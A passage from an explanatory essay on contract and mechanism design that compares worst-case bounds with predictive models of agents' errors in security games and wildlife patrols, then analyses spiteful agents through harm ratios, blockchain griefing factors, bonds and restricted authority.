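If the agent has no unknown actions, a principal that offers a share of 1/3 earns 1.875 less than it would with the standard contract. The principal accepts this possible loss to guard against an action that takes no effort, succeeds 60% of the time and is just attractive enough for the agent to choose it over working. Carroll himself raises the objection that it is unrealistic to let the agent produce large amounts of output without effort.

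Carroll replies in part that the principal need not imagine a vast set of hidden options, because the best contract and its guarantee stay the same if the agent has at most one unknown action. This result requires that the unknown action could take almost any form. Carroll concedes that it would not hold if the principal worried only about actions close to the ones it knows.

He also shows that the principal can use what it knows about costs to improve the guarantee. If it knows the minimum cost to the agent of each level of expected output, and this minimum rises at a constant or increasing rate, a linear contract is still optimal. In the running example, working adds 8 to expected output at a cost of 1, or 1/8 per unit. Suppose the principal knows that any other action costs the agent at least 1/16 for each unit of expected output above what shirking produces. The best share then falls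 to about 0.29, and the guarantee rises from 4 to about 4.8. If the minimum is 1/8 per unit, the principal can guarantee almost 7.875.

Dütting and colleagues report that linear contracts also give the best guarantee to a principal that knows every action's cost and average reward but not the odds of each outcome. Both parties' expected payoffs under a linear contract depend only on these costs and averages, so mistaken odds do no harm. In the earlier example with three levels of effort, the best linear contract earns the principal 3 whatever the odds, while the optimal contract earns 3.5 if the principal has the odds exactly right. The loss can be much larger in other problems, and with n actions the best linear contract may earn as little as 1/n of what the optimal one does.

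Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, offer a more general defence of worst-case design, as a way to find good mechanisms whether or not the worst case is likely. They argue that a mechanism designed for one fully specified environment tends to exploit that environment's peculiarities. In an example from Carroll's survey, two bidders have identical values exactly half the time. The seller can then capture all the gains from trade by making each bidder bet on whether their reports will match, but the bet depends on everyone agreeing about the odds. Brooks and Du expect the environments that are hardest for the designer to leave less room for such tricks, and so to produce simple mechanisms that work elsewhere too. They also discuss Tilman Börgers's criticism, which is that the designer could instead build a mechanism that adapts to whatever environment it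 is used in. They answer that people could not play such an elaborate mechanism as intended.

Designers can also use their beliefs to choose among the designs with the best guarantee. Pavan (2025) does this for a buyer that does not fully trust its model of a seller's costs. The buyer first finds all the mechanisms that maximise its worst-case payoff, then picks the one that does best if its model is right. In the running example the second step changes nothing, because only one fixed contract guarantees 4. To benefit from a belief that unknown actions are unlikely, the principal would have to accept a lower guarantee. Offering a share of 0.2 instead of 1/3 lowers its worst-case payoff by 0.8 and raises its payoff by 1.2 if the agent works.

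## Should the principal predict the agent's errors or prepare for the worst?

The guarantees in the last two sections do not depend on how often agents make each mistake. A principal that can predict these frequencies could instead choose the contract that earns it the most on average, but it may lose heavily if the agent behaves differently. Researchers have compared the two approaches most often in security games, with people playing the attacker. Most of the experiments come from a group at the University of Southern California whose software schedules patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. A cautious method outperformed the group's best predictive model at first, but later lost to an improved model.

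### A formula for errors

The quantal response model has an exact formula for how often an agent chooses each action. If Uᵢ is the agent's expected payoff from action i, then

probability of action i = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

The number λ measures the agent's precision. When λ is 0, the agent picks every action equally often, and as λ grows, its behaviour approaches a best response. How many times as often it picks one action as another depends only on λ times the difference between their payoffs. With λ = 1, the agent picks an action that pays 1 more than the alternative about 2.7 times as often, and one that pays 3 more about 20 times as often. The value of λ depends on the unit of payoff, so a principal that switched from dollars to cents would have to divide λ by 100.

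In the running example, working is better for the agent by 0.8t − 1, so

probability of working = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(0.8t − 1)))

With λ = 1, the best payment is about 3. The agent then works 80% of the time and the principal's expected payoff is about 5.2, compared with about 4.4 at the standard payment of 1.25. Raising the payment further would make the agent shirk less often, but the extra pay would cost more than the extra work is worth.

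| λ | Best payment on success | How often the agent works | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.36 | about 1.3 | 50% | 4.4 |
| 1 | about 3 | 80% | 5.2 |
| 10 | about 1.75 | 98% | 7.3 |
| no errors | 1.25 | 100% | 7.875 |

The best payment rises and then falls as the agent becomes more precise, because paying an agent who chooses at random achieves nothing and a very precise agent needs only a small margin. The principal does worst with an agent in between, who responds only weakly to pay. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in the defender's payoffs in a simulated network of eight computers. The defender's best payoff was −47.3 against an almost random attacker (λ = 0.1), fell to −51.2 at λ = 0.5, and then rose towards −48.9 as the attacker became more precise.

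### Early tests with people

In the experiments, a volunteer plays a thief who picks one of eight gates, which stand for the airport's eight terminals. Guards cover three of the gates. The volunteer knows what each gate pays if it has no guard, what it costs if it has one, and usually the probability of each case. If a guard covers gate i with probability xᵢ, and the attacker's reward and penalty there are Rᵢ and Pᵢ (a negative number), then the attacker's expected payoff is

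Uᵢ = (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ + xᵢPᵢ

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, introduced a method called COBRA, which makes two allowances for human attackers. One is a fixed margin of error, ε, which works like δ in a robust contract. The other is a bias in how people perceive probabilities. People who know little about a set of possibilities tend to treat them as equally likely, and they move away from this starting point too slowly as they learn more. COBRA therefore assumes that

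perceived probability = α × equal probability + (1 − α) × true probability

With three guards and eight gates, the equal probability is 3/8. If α is 0.5 and guards cover a gate 60% of the time, the attacker thinks they cover it 49% of the time.

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on 218 people, who played 2,960 games. Players earned or lost 15 cents for each point, and payoffs ranged from −10 to 10 points. The margin ε was 2.5 points, and three or four gates typically fell within it. In one of the four sets of payoffs, when players could see the exact probabilities, the defender averaged −0.33 with a version of COBRA and −2.19 with the standard Stackelberg commitment. Standard theory had predicted 0.39 for the standard commitment, but only 5 of 40 players picked a gate that gave the defender that much. The standard commitment, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker, even did worse than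 the maximin commitment, which assumes nothing about the attacker and would have guaranteed the defender at least −1.63.

These payoffs favoured COBRA, because Pita and colleagues had chosen them to make small errors by the attacker harmful to the defender. They also tried a set of payoffs where errors did less harm. When players could see the probabilities, the standard commitment beat every version of COBRA they first tried on that set. A version with a new value of α then averaged −1.35 against −1.5 for the standard commitment, but this is weak evidence because they looked for the new value after seeing the first results. The last set of payoffs was zero-sum, so the standard commitment was also the maximin one and allowing for a margin of error made no difference.

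In the group's next method, BRQR ("best response to quantal response"), the defender assumes that attackers follow the quantal response formula and chooses the coverage that gives it the highest average payoff. BRQR has no fixed margin. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, estimated λ as the value that made people's observed choices most likely. Choices by 80 people in 35 games gave λ = 0.55, and data from the COBRA experiments gave 0.76. At 0.55, an attacker picks a gate that is better by one point about 1.7 times as often as the alternative.

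Yang and colleagues then tested ten commitments on each of seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 people playing each game. About two thirds of choices were not the attacker's best response. The BRQR commitments earned the defender significantly more than maximin in all seven sets, more than the standard commitment in six, and more than COBRA in five.

One of COBRA's losses shows the danger of a fixed margin. COBRA left one gate unguarded because attacking it earned only 1 point. After allowing for biased perception, COBRA valued this attack at about 3.1 points less than the attacker's best option, just outside the 2.9-point margin used for that game. But 14% of players chose the gate, and the defender lost 6 points each time. Some of these choices may not have been mistakes, since the gate offered a certain gain, while the gate with the highest average payoff was guarded more than half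 the time. BRQR gives every gate some chance of attack, so it protects a gate where the defender would lose a lot, even if the attacker would gain little.

### A bound without a cutoff

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH, which has no cutoff and doesn't predict how often attackers err. Let γ be the payoff that the defender plans on if the attacker chooses its best target. MATCH makes γ as high as possible, provided that for every other target j

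γ − defender's payoff from j ≤ β × (attacker's best payoff − attacker's payoff from j)

With β = 1, an attacker's error reduces the defender's payoff by at most as much as it reduces the attacker's own. This bound holds whatever the attacker's reason for the choice, including spite. Setting β to 0 gives the maximin commitment, and a very large β gives the standard one.

The same constraint can be applied to the running example. If the agent shirks instead of working, the principal loses 0.8 × (10 − t) and the agent gives up 0.8t − 1. The principal therefore needs

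0.8 × (10 − t) ≤ β × (0.8t − 1)

The lowest payment that satisfies this is 1.25 × (8 + β)/(1 + β). With β = 1 the payment is 5.625, which leaves the principal 3.94 if the agent works. With β = 2 it is 4.17, which leaves the principal 5.25 if the agent works. The payment of 3, which is best for a quantal agent with λ = 1, corresponds to β = 4.

The table shows what each payment earns the principal from agents with different levels of precision.

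| Payment | Reason for choosing it | Agent always works | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | Agent always shirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | standard contract | 7.88 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 0.88 |
| 1.75 | best for λ = 10 | 7.43 | 7.31 | 4.78 | 0.83 |
| 3 | best for λ = 1, or β = 4 | 6.30 | 6.30 | 5.19 | 0.70 |
| 4.17 | β = 2 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 4.84 | 0.58 |
| 5.625 | β = 1 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 3.84 | 0.44 |

With β = 1, the principal earns less from either kind of quantal agent than it would under the standard contract. Equal losses are a natural target in the gate game, where both sides' payoffs have the same range. But in the running example, the principal loses 8 in output when the agent shirks, while the agent saves only 1, so the principal has to pay a great deal to make their losses equal. A principal using MATCH therefore can't reuse a value of β in a new problem without checking what it will cost.

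A wrong estimate of λ does less harm here than ignoring errors. A principal that assumes λ = 10 when the true value is 1 earns 4.78 instead of 5.19. One that makes the opposite mistake earns 6.30 instead of 7.31. Both do better than they would by paying 1.25.

### How MATCH beat the first model

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR on 363 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played 8,823 games in 104 settings. Earlier studies had used ten settings or fewer. Four of the 104 settings came from earlier work, and in these the two methods guarded the gates in much the same way. Pita and colleagues picked the other 100 from 1,000 computer-generated sets of payoffs, to include cases where the methods' commitments were very similar and cases where they were very different. They set β to 1 throughout, without trying to tune it.

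MATCH earned the defender significantly more than BRQR in two of the four older settings, with no significant difference in the other two. In the 100 new settings, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and BRQR in 6, with no significant difference in 52. Between 25 and 42 people played each new setting, which may have been too few to detect a real difference in either direction.

BRQR did badly partly because its model was wrong. In 83 of the 100 new settings, a statistical test rejected the distribution of choices that the model predicted. A poor value of λ might have caused this, so Pita and colleagues took 15 of the settings where MATCH had outperformed BRQR and estimated λ separately for each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. Another 41 people then played these settings, and MATCH did significantly better in eight, with no significant difference in the other seven. The test still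 rejected the model's predictions in all 15.

Because MATCH had already won these 15 settings, the retest can't show how a well-tuned BRQR would do in general. But tuning λ didn't repair the model. If people's behaviour followed the formula, one value of λ should have worked at least roughly for all the settings. The wide range of estimates suggests that λ was making up for something the model had left out.

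### How a better model beat MATCH

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random choice of the quantal response model but changed what attackers care about. In their model, called SUQR (for "subjective utility quantal response"), attackers don't multiply payoffs by probabilities. They add up a simple score for each gate:

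score = w₁ × probability of a guard + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

The probability of an attack on a gate is proportional to exp(score). Nguyen and colleagues estimated the score's weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from 33 people who played ten games. With these weights, raising the probability of a guard by ten percentage points deters attackers as much as cutting the reward by about 2.7 points.

For comparison, at a gate with a reward of 5 and a penalty of −5 that guards cover 3/8 of the time, ordinary quantal response with λ = 0.76 is equivalent, for small changes, to weights of about −7.6 on coverage, 0.48 on the reward and 0.29 on the penalty. The people in the experiment therefore cared more about the chance of meeting a guard, and less about the size of the reward and penalty, than expected payoffs imply. This may reflect a dislike of being caught as well as errors in calculation. The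 model doesn't distinguish between these causes, and the defender doesn't need to know which is responsible as long as the attackers behave like the people in the experiment.

SUQR described behaviour far better than ordinary quantal response, but its predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in only 51 of the 100 settings from the MATCH study. For ordinary quantal response, Nguyen and colleagues counted 8 such settings, while Pita and colleagues had counted 17.

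Nguyen and colleagues then tested defenders who best-respond to SUQR against defenders who use MATCH. The 547 participants played 11,102 games. The main comparisons used 22 sets of payoffs, chosen because the methods recommended clearly different commitments. The table shows the number of settings in which each method did significantly better.

| Attackers | Source of the SUQR weights | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
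|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | similar workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | online workers, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | online workers, 8 gates | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | online workers, 24 gates | 11 | 10 | 1 |

SUQR did best when its weights came from the same kind of people playing the same kind of game. Its lead shrank when Nguyen and colleagues changed either the people or the game. It grew again after they re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in the larger game. In every comparison, SUQR won more settings than it lost, even when its weights came from different people or a different game.

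The experts, 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, were somewhat more precise than the online workers (an estimated λ of 0.91 versus 0.77) but still far from perfectly rational. Against them, the SUQR commitment earned the defender more than the standard commitment in all 22 settings, and significantly more in 19. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated a new set of weights from the experts' choices, but had too little access to the experts to test it.

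Nguyen and colleagues also gave MATCH the benefit of their model. They used the learned score to measure what an attacker gives up, and they chose the value of β that would earn the most if attackers followed SUQR. Against this version, the SUQR commitment won only 5 settings and lost 3. With either change alone, SUQR had won 8 and lost 2. Most of SUQR's advantage over MATCH therefore came from knowing more about the attackers. A defender can also use that knowledge to set a bound, so these results don't mean that predicting is inherently better than limiting losses.

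Later work exposed a weakness in SUQR. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes experiments in which people played poachers over several rounds. The players avoided the most heavily guarded areas and attacked those with moderate to very low coverage. But when researchers fitted SUQR to the data, the weight on the probability of a guard came out positive, so a defender who trusted it would have expected more guards to attract more attacks. A straight-line score can't represent the players' behaviour, so the researchers replaced the probability with a curve that gives extra weight to high probabilities and less to low and medium ones.

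More recent simulations have not settled the choice between models and bounds. Rahman and colleagues, who showed in their work on ties how a quantal commitment can beat the standard one, also tried commitments that hedge over six values of λ from 0.5 to 50. In their 16-machine network, the defender averaged −77.22 by hedging, −77.25 by assuming λ = 2, and −77.44 with the standard commitment. Hedging over λ therefore added little in that game, but they did not test MATCH.

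### Evidence from wildlife parks

Attackers in these experiments have only a few minutes and a few dollars at stake, whereas poachers' livelihoods are at stake. Rangers patrol the same parks for years and record the snares they find, so there is more data on poaching than on terrorism or sabotage. The records are incomplete because rangers miss well-hidden snares and rarely visit some areas.

Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, tested a system called PAWS, which learns from such records where poachers are likely to strike. They selected areas that rangers had seldom patrolled and sorted them by predicted risk, but didn't tell the rangers how each area was classified. In Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, rangers found signs of poaching in 23 of the 54 square kilometres they patrolled in high-risk areas, and in 3 of the 23 they patrolled in low-risk areas.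 In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, they found signs in 21 of 64 square kilometres in high-risk areas and none in low-risk areas.

Rangers in Uganda walked about twice as far per square kilometre in the high-risk areas, which may explain part of the difference there. Patrol effort was more even in Cambodia, so that result is more convincing. Both tests show that a model can predict the behaviour of real offenders in places with little past data, but not that patrols based on the model reduce poaching or work better than patrols based on a bound.

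Xu and colleagues also combined prediction with caution when planning patrols. Their method gives less value to patrolling an area if the prediction for it is uncertain. They report that this increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%, but they calculated that figure rather than measuring it in the field. They scored both the cautious plan and an ordinary one on the uncertainty-adjusted measure that the cautious plan maximises, so the cautious plan was almost certain to do at least as well.

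A model based on past behaviour can also become wrong when the defender acts on its predictions, because moving rangers changes how poachers behave. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, found that more patrols in one area deterred poaching there in the next period, but poachers then moved to neighbouring areas. PAWS used past patrols in an area to predict poaching there, but not past patrols next door. It could therefore learn that patrols deter poachers without learning where the poachers go instead.

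### Choosing between a model and a bound

A model is most useful to a principal who has data on similar agents in similar conditions and whose contract won't change how they behave. A company that pays hundreds of salespeople under several schemes can estimate how often they respond to a given bonus and check the estimate against new data. Even a few hundred observations may be enough, as in the game with 24 gates. The model must describe what agents care about, since a better value of λ couldn't make up for the wrong score.

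A bound is more useful when the principal has little data, when the task or the agents are new, or when one bad outcome would matter more than the average. MATCH did well against ordinary quantal response without tuning, although its success with β = 1 came from games in which both sides had similar amounts at stake. For a contract, the principal should first calculate how much each value of β would cost. It can also use a rough model to choose β and still limit its losses if the model is wrong.

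The attackers in the laboratory earned more by choosing well, and in the later studies the experimenters removed people who missed an obviously best gate. The results therefore concern people who want the reward but misjudge how to get it, or who also care about something else, such as avoiding risk. Such people make fewer costly mistakes when the difference in pay grows. An agent indifferent to the reward would not make fewer mistakes, and if it shirks no matter what the contract pays, a higher payment only costs the principal more.

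## What can a principal do about an agent that wants to cause harm?

In the running example so far, the worst the agent could do was shirk. Suppose it can also sabotage the project, which costs it nothing, earns no pay and leaves the principal with −10. Under the standard contract, which pays 1.25 for success, an agent that sabotages the project instead of working gives up only 0.125. The principal's expected payoff falls from 7.875 to −10, a loss of 17.875. The harm ratio is the principal's loss from an action divided by what the agent gives up by taking it, which here is 143. This version of the example is hypothetical, as are the figures calculated from it below.

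An agent that cares only about its own payoff would never choose sabotage, because working and shirking both pay more, but an agent that wants to do harm might. The principal's best protection against such an agent depends on whether the prospect of losing money would deter it.

### Spite with a price

Economists usually model spite by subtracting part of the other party's payoff from the agent's own. A spiteful agent then maximises its own payoff minus s times the principal's. With s = 0.5, for example, it would give up 50 cents to cost the principal a dollar. In the running example, the agent values its two extreme options at

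working: 0.9t − 1 − s × 0.9(10 − t)

sabotage: 0 − s × (−10) = 10s

Working is at least as good as sabotage when

t ≥ (1 + 19s) / (0.9(1 + s))

The 19 is the difference between the 9 from working and the −10 from sabotage. The factor 1 + s appears because a spiteful agent values pay both for the money and for making the principal poorer. If s is at least about 0.01, a payment that deters sabotage also deters shirking.

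At s = 0.1 the principal must pay 2.93 and gets 6.36. At s = 0.5 it must pay 7.78 and gets only 2. At s = 0.8 the payment reaches 10, the whole value of success. When s is higher than that, no payment is worth making, so the principal should not hire the agent and gets 0. Paying for ordinary failures as well wouldn't help, because both parties care only about expected pay. The principal also can't count on a spiteful agent to refuse the job, since the job is the agent's opportunity to do harm.

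An agent with spite s prefers a harmful action if s times the principal's loss exceeds what the agent gives up, that is, if the harm ratio exceeds 1/s. A principal that keeps every harm ratio at or below β therefore deters all agents with s up to 1/β. At a payment of 7.78, sabotage costs the agent 6 and the principal 12, so the ratio is 2 and the contract deters spite up to 0.5. MATCH, the method for security games described earlier, limits the same ratio.

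George (2023), in *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, proves this link between the ratio and spite for games in general. He points out that a designer can calculate the ratio without knowing why anyone would want to do harm. The designer needs only an upper limit on what the attacker could gain from outside the game. At a payment of 4.44, for example, sabotage costs the agent 3. This deters an agent with s = 0.2, and a selfish agent whom a competitor has offered a bribe of up to 3.

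### How spiteful are people?

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, estimated the strength of spite from games in which strangers divided $10. One player demanded a share, and if the other refused, both got nothing. In the last of ten rounds, players refused 18% of demands for about $6 and 35% of demands for about $7 or more.

A fixed amount of spite cannot explain both the refusals and the demands. If spite were fixed, the refusals would imply s = 3/7 for the typical player. Such a player would do better by demanding $7 than $6, yet 80% of players demanded about $6 or less. Levine therefore assumes that people are harsher towards anyone who seems spiteful, and that a large demand makes a player seem spiteful. In his preferred estimates, s towards an average stranger is about 0.69 for 20% of people and 0.22 for another 52%. The remaining 28% are mildly altruistic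 and would give up a dollar to give a stranger about $7.40.

Levine then used these estimates to predict play in another game, where two players take turns choosing whether to grab most of a growing sum or pass. He had to set the altruists' level of altruism using play at the final move. Under his model, players' earlier moves fell short of their best choices by an average of 1.5 cents per game, compared with 14.5 cents assuming they care only about money.

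If agents in the running example had the same mix of types, the principal would have to pay about 9.25 to deter all of them, which would leave it with about 0.7. It would do better to pay 4.68 and average about 1.8, even though the most spiteful fifth of agents would still commit sabotage.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because most of the refusals responded to an uneven offer. Refusing such an offer from a stranger is very different from wrecking the project of an employer who pays well. Levine also warns that his formula would not suit large stakes. But even weak spite is enough to cause harm when the agent gives up little by causing it, as was the case for the Melbourne buyers who had told small lies.

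### Harm that costs almost nothing

Spite affects behaviour only if people can change each other's payoffs. Levine illustrates this with a market experiment in which nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them. By the seventh round, the price had risen to $9.95 or $10 in every session, as standard theory predicts. A buyer who bids low misses the object but doesn't reduce the $10 that the other participants share, because the seller trades with someone else, so spiteful and selfish buyers have the same best bid.

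Other auctions make it easy for losers to harm the winner. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder should bid what the item is worth to them, since their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. A spiteful bidder can bid higher to raise the price a rival pays. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) gives an example with two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If one bids truthfully and the other has s = 1, the spiteful bidder's best bid is halfway between their own value and 1.

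The harm ratio helps explain why overbidding tempts a spiteful bidder. A bidder with a value of 0.5 who bids 0.51 loses money only if the rival's value falls between those two numbers. The bidder's expected loss is 0.00005, while the rival's is about 0.005, or 99 times as much. Raising the bid to 0.75 costs the bidder 0.031 and the rival 0.094, a ratio of only 3. Even a slightly spiteful bidder will therefore overbid a little, and the overbid will grow with the bidder's spite.

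The seller gains from this kind of spite. In standard theory, a second-price auction earns the same average revenue as a first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bids. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2005) found in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* that the second-price auction earns more if bidders are equally spiteful but still care about their own profit.

Real bidders may also have commercial reasons to harm each other. In Israel's 2020 auction of 5G frequencies, the Cellcom group paid 30% more than the Pelephone group for a worse bundle, and its chief executive said that its rivals had chosen to hurt it. Companies that compete for customers can profit from a rival's losses, so a bidder that harms its rivals may be maximising its own long-run profit.

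In *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) look for single-item auctions in which no bidder can harm another at no cost to themselves. They also require that bidding truthfully is always best and never loses a bidder money. The only auctions that qualify fix a price for each bidder in advance, make offers in a fixed order, and sell to the first bidder who accepts. Nobody's bid can then change what another bidder pays, but the item may go to someone who values it less than a bidder further down the list. If the designer also insists that no loser bids more than the winner, or that the rules treat all bidders alike, the only mechanism left never sells the item.

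Even fixed prices don't protect against bidders who are willing to lose money to harm others. Suppose the first bidder values the item at 4.90, the price is 5, and the next bidder would gain 50 by buying it. The first bidder can buy the item at a loss of 0.10 and deprive the next bidder of the 50, which is a harm ratio of 500.

### Capping the harm ratio

Blockchain designers have made the most deliberate use of the harm ratio. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. In a proof-of-stake system, participants called validators deposit some of the system's currency to vote on new entries, and they earn rewards for voting correctly. Some attackers may want to damage the system or other validators rather than earn these rewards.

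In *The Triangle of Harm*, Vitalik Buterin, who worked on Ethereum's proof-of-stake design, recommends that designers cap the harm ratio for each kind of attack. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) calls this ratio the griefing factor, after a slang term for spoiling other people's video games. A system has a griefing factor of N if an attacker can give up $1 to cost the other participants $N. The factor is infinite if the harm costs the attacker nothing.

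In Buterin's example, 100 validators each earn 1 for signing a message. An attacker who controls just over half of them can leave other validators' messages out of the ledger. Those validators earn nothing and the attacker loses nothing, so the griefing factor is infinite. Buterin's remedy is to reduce everyone's reward in proportion to the number of missing signatures. If an attacker with 50 validators now excludes 10 others, each remaining validator earns 0.9. The attacker loses 5, the excluded validators lose 10, and the 40 bystanders lose 4, so the griefing factor is 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8. Across all attacks of this kind, the factor lies between 2 and 3.

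The remedy penalises innocent bystanders because the record often doesn't show who is at fault. If a validator's message is missing, the validator may have failed to send it or others may have ignored it. The record looks the same in both cases, so the rules must impose the same losses. Suppose validator A's message is missing, and A loses 2 while validator B loses 1. If A withheld the message, the ratio of the victim's loss to the attacker's is 1/2. If B blocked it, the ratio is 2. As George explains, the two ratios are therefore reciprocals, and at least one of them must be 1 or more.

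Buterin, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol*, compared an attacker's losses with its victims' in a version of proof of stake that Ethereum tried on a test network. If a validator with 20% of all deposits stops voting while the rest continue, it loses about eleven times as large a fraction of its deposit as the others do. Together, the others lose about 36 cents for each dollar it loses.

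Buterin and colleagues conclude that a validator who abstains always loses a larger share of its deposit than the others lose of theirs. But under their formulas, a small validator can cost the others much more money than it loses. If almost a third of the others are offline, a validator with 1% of the deposits may hold the deciding vote. If it then abstains, it costs the others about 25 times what it loses.

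A designer can also overlook an attack. *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) reports a search for attacks on pools of staked currency. When the attacker and the victim each held 30% of the stake, the attacker lost 0.4% and the victim lost 10.8%, a ratio of 27. A cap on the harm ratio therefore needs a complete list of actions, as a δ-robust contract does.

Measuring harm within a single round can also be misleading. In Buterin's first example, the excluded validators have no reason to stay. If they leave and the total reward stays at 100, the attacker's income rises from about 51 to 100, so an attack that looked like spite earns the attacker more in the long run. Buterin calculates that even with a cap of 3, small attacks can become profitable if rewards rise too quickly when validators leave. One of his defences is to limit how fast validators can leave, which gives the others time to respond and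 makes the attack more expensive.

### Bonds

The principal in the running example can lower the harm ratio without raising pay by asking the agent for a bond. The agent hands over 2 before starting, gets it back if there is no sabotage, and forfeits it to the principal otherwise. Sabotage then leaves the agent with −2 and the principal with −8, so the condition for working becomes

t ≥ (17s − 1) / (0.9(1 + s))

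At s = 0.5, a bond of 2 lowers the required payment from 7.78 to 5.56. Expected pay falls by 2, the full amount of the bond, so the principal's payoff doubles from 2 to 4. A larger bond would help further, but only up to 3.25, because beyond that the principal has to keep pay high enough to prevent shirking.

The bond deters the agent partly because the principal receives the forfeited money, and the agent suffers from seeing the principal compensated. If the parties agreed to destroy the money instead, the payment would have to be about 6.30, leaving the principal 3.33. But a principal that keeps the bond can gain by falsely accusing the agent, so the parties need evidence of sabotage that both accept.

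A bond gets around limited liability only if the agent has money to hand over, as validators do when they make deposits. In the design that Buterin and colleagues describe, a validator who votes for conflicting versions of the ledger can lose its whole deposit. The two signed votes are sufficient proof, and whoever reports them receives 4% of the deposit. Unless the network is split, attackers can make two conflicting versions final only if validators with at least a third of all deposits vote this way.

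Validators face much smaller penalties for missing votes, because the absence may be accidental or someone else's fault. Buterin and colleagues describe a tension between preventing harm and being fair. Higher penalties help the system recover when many validators stop voting, but honest validators who go offline by accident also lose more. The designers set the penalties so that if half of all validators went offline, those validators would lose half their deposits in 21 days. If nearly everyone voted, validators would earn about 5% a year.

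*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) distinguishes this targeted confiscation from a general fall in the currency's price after an attack. Both can make an attack expensive, but the price fall also hurts honest participants. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025) found that penalties vary considerably among the largest proof-of-stake networks, much as employment contracts vary among firms.

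Bonds can also protect against delay. In the Lightning Network, a system for Bitcoin payments, a payment may pass through several intermediaries, who set money aside until the recipient responds. A recipient who does nothing can tie up everyone's money at little cost. *Griefing-Penalty* (2020) proposes making such a recipient forfeit a deposit. By its calculations, the money needed for an attack rises about 4.7 times for a payment path of length 4, and about 12 times for one of length 20. That would stop attackers with small budgets, but one with enough money may still go ahead.

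### Hostility without a price

Some agents may want to do harm however much they lose by it. In a Goldfinger attack, someone attacks one cryptocurrency to raise the value of others. *PREStO* (2019) suggests modelling such an attacker's payoff as the negative of everyone else's combined payoff. In the running example, this corresponds to letting s grow without limit. The payment needed to deter sabotage then approaches 21.1, more than twice the value of success. Such an agent behaves like the opponent assumed in the maximin value, and the principal's safest choice is not to hire it.

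Usually the principal doesn't know whether it faces such an agent. Suppose the agent commits sabotage with probability ε, whatever the contract, and otherwise maximises its own payoff. At the standard payment of 1.25, the principal expects

(1 − ε) × 7.875 − ε × 10 = 7.875 − 17.875ε

Hiring is worthwhile only if ε is below 0.44. Raising the payment leaves the principal worse off, because it has no effect on the hostile agent and the principal pays more to the others. At ε = 0.1, the principal expects 6.09 if it pays 1.25, but only 0.80 if it pays 7.78, the amount that would deter an agent with s = 0.5. A bond of 2 doesn't deter the hostile agent either, but it repays the principal for part of the damage.

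Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling used a similar mixture in 2007 to design poker programs. They assumed that the opponent plays a predicted strategy with a fixed probability and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the program. The resulting strategy, which they called a restricted Nash response, gives up some of the gain from exploiting the predicted play to reduce its losses if the prediction is wrong.

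The principal can also change the job itself. Suppose it gives the agent less authority, so that success is worth only 8 but sabotage leaves the principal with −2 instead of −10. A company might do this by letting a salesperson offer only small discounts, which loses some orders but limits the damage from a ruinous deal. A selfish agent still works for 1.25, so the principal expects

(1 − ε) × 6.075 − ε × 2 = 6.075 − 8.075ε

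| Probability that the agent is hostile | Full job | Restricted job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.88 | 6.08 |
| 0.1 | 6.09 | 5.27 |
| 0.2 | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| 0.3 | 2.51 | 3.65 |
| 0.5 | −1.06 | 2.04 |

The restricted job is better once ε exceeds 0.18, and it remains worth offering until ε reaches 0.75. A restriction limits the damage whatever the agent prefers, so it protects the principal even when no pay or bond would change which action the agent prefers.

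Restrictions also help when pay can deter a spiteful agent, because the agent has less to gain from sabotage and so needs less pay to resist it. The next table shows the most the principal can get when it knows the agent's s. A value of 0 means the principal should not hire the agent.

| s | Full job, pay alone | Full job, bond of 2 | Restricted job, pay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.88 | 7.88 | 6.08 |
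| 0.1 | 6.36 | 7.16 | 5.45 |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 6.56 | 4.83 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.47 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.10 |

Restricting the job is better than relying on pay alone once s exceeds about 0.23. A bond of 2 is better than restricting the job until s reaches about 0.63.

### What protection costs when agents are honest

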